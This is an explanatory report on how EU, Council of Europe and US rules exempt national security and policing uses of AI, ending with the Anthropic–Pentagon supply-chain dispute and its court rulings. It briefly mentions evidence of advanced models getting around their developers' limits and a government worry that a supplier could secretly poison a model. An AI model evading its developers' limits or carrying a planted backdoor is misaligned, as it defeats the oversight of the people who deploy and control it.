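The journalists' group Investigate Europe obtained more than 100 documents from the closed meetings at which national ambassadors negotiated the Act. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reports that on 18 November 2022 France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. A source in the Parliament's negotiating team said the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

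The minutes are good evidence of what France wanted and who agreed, but weaker evidence that France caused the result. The word "maintained" implies that the exclusion was already in the draft, as it had been since Slovenia's proposal. With eight other governments in favour, it might well have survived without French pressure.

Most of the government arguments that Maggiore and colleagues quote concern policing. France wrote in November 2023 that police had to be able to search for a person who showed a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Denmark's ambassador argued that any ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The governments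 of France, Greece, Portugal and Italy did not answer the journalists' requests for comment.

France also had commercial reasons. It is home to the AI company Mistral, and its delegation warned that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the rules were too strict. These reasons could explain some resistance to the bans, but they explain the national security clause less well, because a company with both police and intelligence customers gains little from the clause.

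The journalists also wrote that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. The European Commission read the exemption much more narrowly in guidelines published 13 days later. It explained that preventing crime and protecting public security are police purposes, and that AI systems used for them fall under the Act. It also applied the Act to Europol and Frontex, the EU's own police and border agencies. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how far the exemption extends.

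### What police may do under the Act

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance from their bodies or faces, without their taking part. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to ban its live use in public places without exception. The final Act bans live use by or for the police but allows it for three purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
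- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in 16 types of serious crime, where the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison.

Maggiore and colleagues found that France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes. The Act's list includes terrorism, murder and rape, but also the vague category of "environmental crime". Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones and largely got one. Under an explanatory note in the Act, prisons and border control areas are not public places.

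Each country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and that law may be stricter than the Act. The police then need an assessment of the effect on people's rights, an entry in an EU database, and advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from EU police cooperation and may decide not to apply the ban on live use.

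The Parliament wanted to stop police and border guards from using emotion recognition systems, which are meant to infer feelings from a face or voice, but the final ban covers only workplaces and schools. Police can therefore use these systems on suspects, subject to the high-risk rules once those apply, but generally not on their own officers, because a police station is a workplace.

The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation. According to the European Commission, the exception for police covers labelling or filtering sets of biometric data that they acquired lawfully. Investigate Europe overstated this exception when it reported that police would be free to use the banned systems. The Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It allows software that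 supports a human assessment of facts linked to a crime, and it does not ban most predictions about where crime will happen. Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries that admitted to using predictive policing.

Security demand clearly weakened these bans, since the minutes record that the governments asked for the changes. Policing is also within the EU's powers, so the governments could not argue that the EU lacked the authority to regulate it.

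### The Treaty and the Court of Justice

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and the EU's 2016 data protection laws already had a similar exclusion. Some exemption from the AI Act was therefore likely whatever France did.

The Court of Justice has read such exclusions narrowly. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications and locations. The Court held that EU law still applies when a government imposes such duties on private companies, even for national security. Only national security measures that the state carries out itself fall outside EU law. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" does not make this distinction and so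 arguably conflicts with the case law. Governments had proposed almost the same wording in 2021 for a planned regulation on the privacy of electronic communications.

A reasonable reply is that the Court was interpreting an existing EU law that regulated telecoms companies. The Treaties don't obviously require the EU to regulate every contractor that uses AI for an intelligence service, so its legislators could leave those contractors out of a new law. If a case comes before it, the Court seems more likely to read "exclusively" and "national security" strictly than to strike down the exemption.

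Applying the exemption would require separating national security from public security, which is the concern of ordinary policing. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. EU law defines public security in very similar terms. The Court distinguished the two by reasoning that a threat to national security is more serious and arises from particular circumstances, whereas the risk of disturbances or serious crime is general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer can hardly apply that distinction in advance, when putting a product on the market.

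Data protection law still covers some of the intelligence work that the AI Act exempts. Vogiatzoglou reads it as applying when the personal data came from a private company or a police force, as with a photograph from a shop's camera. A government could dispute this if it had bought the data without ordering anyone to collect it.

By Stigler's test, the need for secrecy did not justify an exemption this wide. The Act lets police register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and legislators could have offered intelligence services something similar. The Treaty better explains the complete exemption, but not why it had to include private contractors.

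### A face recognition system at a protest

Suppose police expect 20,000 people at a protest in late 2026. The police use a commercial face recognition system that its maker also sells to an intelligence service.

1. The sale: because the maker sells for mixed purposes, it has to meet the product rules for high-risk systems, but these do not start until December 2027. If this model is already on the market by then and its design does not change significantly, the maker and the police have until August 2030.
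2. Live scanning to prevent crime: the police compare every face in the crowd with a watch list, in case someone causes trouble. The Act already bans this. No judge can approve it, because general crime prevention is not one of the permitted purposes.
3. Live scanning for one suspect: the police learn that a man wanted for murder will be on the march. They can look for him if national law allows it, with the rights assessment, the database entry and a judge's approval. They cannot arrest him on the strength of the software's match alone.
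4. Searching the recordings a week later: the ban on live use does not apply. From December 2027 the police will usually have to seek approval within 48 hours, and they may not search without a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. Until then their main limits are national law and EU data protection law, which allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.
5. Claiming national security: the police scan the whole crowd again and give national security as the reason. If they are still looking for people who might break windows, their purpose has not changed and the ban still applies.
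6. Working for the intelligence service: the service asks the police to run a live search for members of a suspected terrorist cell, to gather intelligence. The Act does not apply to that use, so it requires no approval, database entry or rights assessment. The maker's product duties remain.

Someone in the crowd could not tell whether surveillance was a genuine intelligence operation or was falsely claimed to be for national security. The cameras, the software and perhaps the officers would be the same, and the people making the claim would hold the evidence of what the surveillance was for. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, told Investigate Europe that oversight mostly starts after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

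An intelligence service might use an AI system to look for terrorists, find none, and instead tell the police who broke a window. According to the European Commission's guidelines, even temporary use for policing brings a system under the Act. But the guidelines' paragraphs on the exemption do not settle whether police "use" a system when they only act on a name it produced.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security, so it would apply even where the AI Act does not. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia after the Moscow police used face recognition to find a man who had protested alone and peacefully on the underground. But such a ruling can take years, and this one concerned a protest in 2019.

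### Hungary and Pride

Hungary tested the AI Act's rules on police use of AI without relying on the exemption. In March 2025 its parliament let the authorities ban events that broke the country's child protection law, which in practice meant Pride marches. It also let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway and fine them up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The government said the law was meant to protect children, so by its own account this was policing and the AI Act applied.

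Attending a banned march is not one of the Act's 16 types of crime, so live face recognition would have been illegal. It is less clear whether Hungary's system was live. Police send pictures to a state institute, which compares them with official photographs, and rights groups argued that the results came back quickly enough to count as live. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not fine the participants.

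Regulators could not enforce the bans until 2 August 2025, five weeks after the march. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no regulator had announced any action under the bans a year after they entered into force. If regulators don't enforce the bans, a government that wants to monitor a protest may have less need for an exemption.

### The Council of Europe convention

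The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(2) lets a country exempt AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and a separate clause excludes national defence entirely.

"Related to" is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively", so a system with both police and intelligence uses could qualify, at least for its intelligence uses. But Article 3(2) comes with the understanding that these activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, a condition missing from Article 2(3) of the AI Act. This adds little in practice for EU countries because, as Vogiatzoglou notes, they already have those obligations. She finds the exclusion hard to justify when the same organisation created the European Convention on Human Rights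 without such an exclusion.

### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left Article 2(3) unchanged. Its main effect on policing is to delay the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include biometrics, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which reported that the Parliament backed its version of the changes by 569 votes to 45.

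The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The delay also benefits employers, schools and banks, so it is poor evidence of pressure from security agencies. Those agencies still benefit, because police can search recorded footage for another 16 months without the approvals the Act would have required. National regulators also kept supervision of AI systems that police and border authorities provide, when the European Union gave the Commission's AI Office more power over other systems.

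The omnibus added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026. It lets the authorities generate abuse material to investigate or prosecute crime, if national law already gives them that power. This exception is tied to a particular task and a particular legal power, while the national security exemption in Article 2(3) requires neither.

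The Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since August 2026, apart from a four-month delay for marking the output of older generative systems. People generally have a right to know that they are talking to a machine or that a system is reading their emotions. But Article 50 exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime, subject to safeguards, so police may not have to tell a suspect that they are using emotion recognition. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that the Commission issued draft guidelines on Article 50 in 2026. Guidelines can clarify these exemptions, but removing them would require legislators to change the Act.

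### Shared suppliers

Some people in defence worry that the exemption protects them too little. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Cheverton (2025) argues that the boundaries of such exemptions are "porous" because armies and civilians use the same technology. Strict rules on police AI could shrink the market for surveillance tools and make them more expensive for intelligence services. Rules on general-purpose models could change the models that military software runs on. An enemy could use a public register of AI systems to learn which commercial model a secret one is built on.

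Cheverton spent 15 years at Britain's defence ministry, and PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence and intelligence customers, sponsored the paper. It appeared in June 2025, before the Act's high-risk rules had started, so its claims about costs were predictions. The mechanism is still plausible, and Vogiatzoglou, who worries about abuse of the exemption, describes much the same one. Intelligence services may lack the money and skills to build their own systems. A supplier that also has civilian customers must then make two versions or sell everyone the compliant one, and she doubts that a version purely for national security would be profitable.

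If they are right, the exemption will affect what agencies may do with the products more than the products themselves. An intelligence service would buy software that had passed the civilian tests and could then use it on a crowd without a judge's approval. Cheverton recommends that armed forces adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools where they can, because this would save money and help equipment work together. She adds that military and civilian AI systems may have to share airspace.

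## Separate rules for AI in US national security agencies

The United States had no general AI law from which to exempt its security agencies, so it divided the government's own AI into two groups with separate rules. American law defines a "national security system" as a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or related secret work. Routine administration such as payroll doesn't count, so a single Pentagon office may use software under both sets of rules. Congress had long kept national security systems outside the ordinary federal rules on computer security, and President Biden's officials used the same division when they wrote rules for AI. Because those rules came from the executive branch, a later president could replace them without a vote in Congress.

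### Two sets of rules under Biden

In March 2024, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-24-10, which covered AI in ordinary government systems that could affect people's safety or rights, such as software that helps decide on benefits. That October, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which came with a separate framework for national security systems. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for high-impact uses, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

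| Duty | M-24-10 (civilian systems) | Memorandum 25 framework (national security systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Realistic tests before use, and review by officials who did not build the system | Much the same, for high-impact uses |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, expected benefits, risks and quality of the data | Similar, for high-impact uses |
| Prohibited uses | No list, but agencies had to stop using AI that did not meet the minimum practices | A list, which included tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights and taking humans out of the president's nuclear decisions |
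| Waivers | From the agency's chief AI officer, with a report to the budget office | From the agency's chief AI officer, with reports inside the government |
| Publication | A yearly list of uses and a summary of waivers | A yearly inventory of high-impact uses for the White House |

The national security rules had testing requirements close to those in M-24-10, and their list of banned uses was stricter than anything in that memo. The two sets of rules differed mainly in what outsiders could learn. M-24-10 also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and, where practicable, to offer an appeal to a human. Some of this gap was unavoidable, since an intelligence agency can hardly notify the people it is watching.

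Just Security objected to separate rules in 2023, when M-24-10 was still a draft, because they essentially exempted significant parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Both have programs that directly affect people inside the United States. Homeland Security uses secret algorithms to pick out travellers for closer checks, and in 2017 its inspector general criticised five social media monitoring pilots for not measuring whether they worked. Memorandum 25 met part of the objection in 2024 by requiring tests, but the public still had little way to check the results.

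In April 2025 President Trump's budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which dropped the separate equity requirements but still required testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals for high-impact AI. National Security Memorandum 25 remained in force for another 14 months.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced Memorandum 25 with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11. It followed a quarrel over whether the AI company Anthropic could limit military uses of its models, and came three days after Executive Order 14409 on reviewing frontier models before release. It has four "pillars":

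- Adoption: agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.
- Adaptation: they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products don't suit.
- Assurance: AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and commanders answer for compliance.

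Under the assurance pillar, agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording is unclear about whether that last condition applies to all four acts or only to modification. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* applies it to all four.

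The military need here is clear, because a supplier that can switch off a targeting system during a battle can stop the operation. But the power to disable a product remotely is also a safety feature. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a civilian product can often withdraw it or send out a correction at once. Under NSPM-11, it would have to persuade the government first. A narrower clause could have allowed emergency corrections while forbidding companies to withdraw service over policy disagreements.

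The memorandum also tells agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can terminate "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The instruction also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

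In a guide on Mondaq, a law firm interprets the clause as targeting AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The clause does not mention such limits, and the pillars are broad enough to cover many other kinds of conduct. A supplier considering a safety restriction would therefore have to guess whether insisting on it twice would count as a pattern.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

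NSPM-11 required the Department of Defense to update its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, within 90 days and to review it every year. The directive was first issued in 2012, and its stated aims include reducing the probability and consequences of failures in weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action.

The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person may assess the situation and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. Three senior officials normally must approve a weapon of this kind before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for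 an "urgent military need".

Much of the debate over the update was about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a large gap, because software that only recommends targets can affect an attack as much as the missile does, and a hurried operator may approve whatever it suggests.

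The update was one of about a dozen tasks with deadlines in NSPM-11. The most relevant to safety were these:

| Task | Deadline in 2026 | What NSPM-11 provides about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | Nothing |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | 3 September | Nothing |
| Annex on sensitive issues | 3 September | Classified |
| Faster purchasing from several suppliers | 3 October | Nothing |
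| Joint strategy for managing AI risks | 3 October | Publication after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | Publication after White House review, "where appropriate" |

By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised Directive 3000.09. Congress may know more than the public, because the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The policy on national security systems matters at least as much, because it directly succeeds Memorandum 25's framework and agencies could follow it without the public ever seeing it.

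### Did NSPM-11 remove safeguards?

NSPM-11 requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties, but EPIC argues that it gives agencies little guidance on how to achieve this, whereas the old framework set out concrete steps. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to other people in the country.

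Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as a move towards restraint. Klare contrasts its demand for "rigorous security and functionality measures" with the administration's earlier hands-off approach, and attributes the change partly to evidence of advanced models getting around their developers' limits. In its fact sheet, the White House likewise promises reliable systems and clear accountability, and dismisses Memorandum 25 as an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

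The definitions in NSPM-11 help to decide between these readings. It defines reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions, controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability as the ability to shape its behaviour towards chosen objectives. All three benefit a soldier whose life depends on the system, so these are safety rules. But an accurate, controllable program for picking out peaceful protesters in a crowd would also satisfy them. Memorandum 25 had banned some uses even when the technology worked perfectly. NSPM-11 mostly bans surveillance that is already unlawful or unauthorised, so it adds little protection for people under surveillance.

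EPIC's account leaves out the order for a new policy on national security systems, which is supposed to be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate." A policy that closely followed M-25-21 could have restored impact assessments and human oversight. To be as protective as the old framework, it would almost certainly also have needed to restore the list of banned uses, which M-25-21 does not have.

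Security demand probably explains part of why the security agencies' specific duties disappeared with the loss of Memorandum 25. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The change of president and his ideology do not fully explain the loss, because the same president also replaced the civilian rules but kept most of their tests and assessments. The dispute with Anthropic is another likely cause, particularly of the clauses on suppliers.

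### Have the accepted levels of risk fallen?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that reasoning like Hegseth's damages the security it is meant to serve. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated the technical task of measuring a risk from the public decision about how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks people already accept.

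According to Khlaaf and Myers West, nobody has made that public decision for AI, so developers have in effect made it themselves. They justify quick adoption by citing a race with China, and they use safety engineering terms more loosely than engineers do. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. AI companies apply the term to broad claims about a model, such as that it will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. Military buyers may then mistake a general-purpose model for a system that has passed military checks. If the model is unreliable or easy to tamper with, it gives an enemy new ways to attack and causes mistakes in battle.

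Engineers often express a safety requirement as the chance that a protective function fails when needed. The lowest of four standard levels allows failure in up to one case in ten, and the highest in no more than one in 10,000. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a function meets the first limit, a tester needs 29 trials in a row without a failure. Meeting the second takes about 30,000. The trials must also resemble real use, and a substantial change to the model may mean starting again. A good score on a general benchmark cannot replace these trials, and an order to adopt the newest models without delay makes them harder to carry out.

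The Pentagon's main system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, works somewhat differently. Suppose an armed drone might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

1. Engineers record the hazard and rate its severity. A possible death makes it catastrophic, the top category.
2. They estimate how probable it is, from frequent to improbable, and combine the two ratings into a risk that is high, serious, medium or low.
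3. They try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on training and procedures last.
4. They check that the changes have worked.
5. An official formally accepts whatever risk remains. The greater the risk, the more senior the official must be.

Software failures are hard to express as probabilities, so the standard instead considers how much control the program has over the hazard. Programs with more control need more rigorous checks.

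The standard supports Khlaaf and Myers West on method, because it requires assessing the risk of a particular hazard in a particular system, and a general evaluation of a model covers neither. It supports them less on thresholds, because it sets no maximum risk for a weapon and Pentagon officials accept the risk without public deliberation. A commander facing an enemy with better drones might reasonably accept a high risk of failure. Hegseth's argument about speed could therefore justify formally accepting a known risk, but not leaving the risk unmeasured.

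The paper offers thin evidence that lower thresholds have already harmed security. It cites a Pentagon task force on generative AI that evaluated general capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice, and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". It also cites the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. Neither example involves a failure in the field. Models have also improved greatly since 2025, which weakens the paper's doubts about their military value. But even a more capable model's failure rate is unknown until someone measures it in the setting where it will be used.

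The argument also concerns civilians at home because, as Khlaaf and Myers West note, military and civilian safety standards can set precedents for each other. If the Pentagon accepted a benchmark score as proof of safety, a hospital regulator would find it harder to require stronger evidence.

### What Congress wrote into the defence acts

Congress has used the annual defence authorisation acts to put some of the missing duties into statute, where a presidential memorandum cannot repeal them. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many promote faster adoption, but Basumallik and colleagues describe several that deal with risk:

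- Section 1533 requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, including their performance, security and compliance with ethical principles.
- Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, with a report due in January 2027.
- Section 1513 calls for security standards for AI contractors, but tells the Pentagon to weigh them against the cost of slowing development.
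- Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, and why. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the section also adds legal reviews to existing provisions on lethal autonomous weapons.

Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track matters such as the "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability" of its AI, according to Lawfare.

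Most of these provisions require a process or a report and let the Pentagon set the standard. The assessments under section 1533 do not have to be finished until January 2028, while NSPM-11 called for faster purchasing by October 2026. Assessments are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, although a targeting program with 20 users might have far more serious consequences than a widely used writing assistant. The committee on advanced AI received no budget or staff of its own, and by the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating it, there was no public sign that it existed.

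The drafts for fiscal 2027 went further. In June the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked the armed services committees to ensure that service members keep the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's text would turn the directive's review process into law. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep data on failures and near misses, and AI would be barred from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

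The Senate committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, and its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The committee also did not directly address the existing waiver for urgent military needs. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy and more freedom over the content, but would require procedures to identify which human authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would also extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning.

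Democrats wrote most of the Senate language, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Small Wars Journal reports that the committee then approved the whole bill 18 to 9. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both drafts as part of a wider effort, not limited to AI, to check the Pentagon's power over policy after quarrels about the war in Iran and the dismissal of senior officers.

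The same war delayed the bill. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because of Iran, and a week later, in July, the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The delay therefore isn't evidence that security agencies defeated the AI provisions. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include strong safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*), and negotiations on the bill continued in November.

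Even if the Senate's text becomes law, its effect will depend heavily on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which would have to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

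## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons or on using AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk. For about two years, Anthropic's terms barred security agencies from using its model, Claude, for either purpose. Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop those limits. When the company refused, officials designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.

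### The contract and the ultimatum

Anthropic already limited military use of Claude when the Pentagon hired it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI received agreements of the same size that month, and OpenAI had received one in June. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The company had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

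In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth ordered similar wording into all Pentagon contracts for AI services and called slow adoption a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

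Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote the surveillance laws. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

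A military operation abroad added to the distrust. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in it, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

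On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. With these two threats, Hegseth treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

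Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. Three measures followed within a week:

- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out.
- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes.

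Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the first two announcements. The agreement covered classified work. OpenAI's published terms accepted all lawful purposes, but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI therefore relied largely on existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted limits of its own. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

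### Two statutes and two courts

Congress wrote both statutes with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind, but it worded them differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
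| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more widely |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay if the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Under either statute, the agency must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

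The 2018 act sends all challenges to one court, so Anthropic had to file two cases, both on 9 March. It challenged the section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online in California, and only the section 4713 designation in Washington. The California judge therefore had to consider much broader measures, including a ban on business unrelated to the military.

### Judge Lin's rulings

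Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures in the California case on 26 March. She noted that officials had never before applied the supply-chain label to an American company, and that Trump's order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic.

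On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She rejected only the claims against agencies that had taken no final action and the argument that Trump had exceeded his powers.

Lin concluded that section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not one. The Pentagon's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

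The government then shifted to a different risk, that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that any other AI supplier could also poison a model. At a hearing in July, government lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque to check the way one checks hardware. This is a serious problem for a military buyer, but it applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models.

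Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedure. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

On due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, Lin found that the government had shut Anthropic out of federal work without telling it why or letting it respond. Real urgency can justify acting before taking those steps, but she saw no evidence of urgency.

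On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial motive for the measures, and whether the government would have taken them anyway. Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason it had become a greater risk. Officials had known about the two limits for years without calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote "we are very close here". Lin inferred that the Pentagon would have made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public, and found that the measures were unlawful retaliation.

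The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the two online orders, in which Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology". The evidence would be weaker if the Pentagon simply bought from another company, which Lin said it was free to do.

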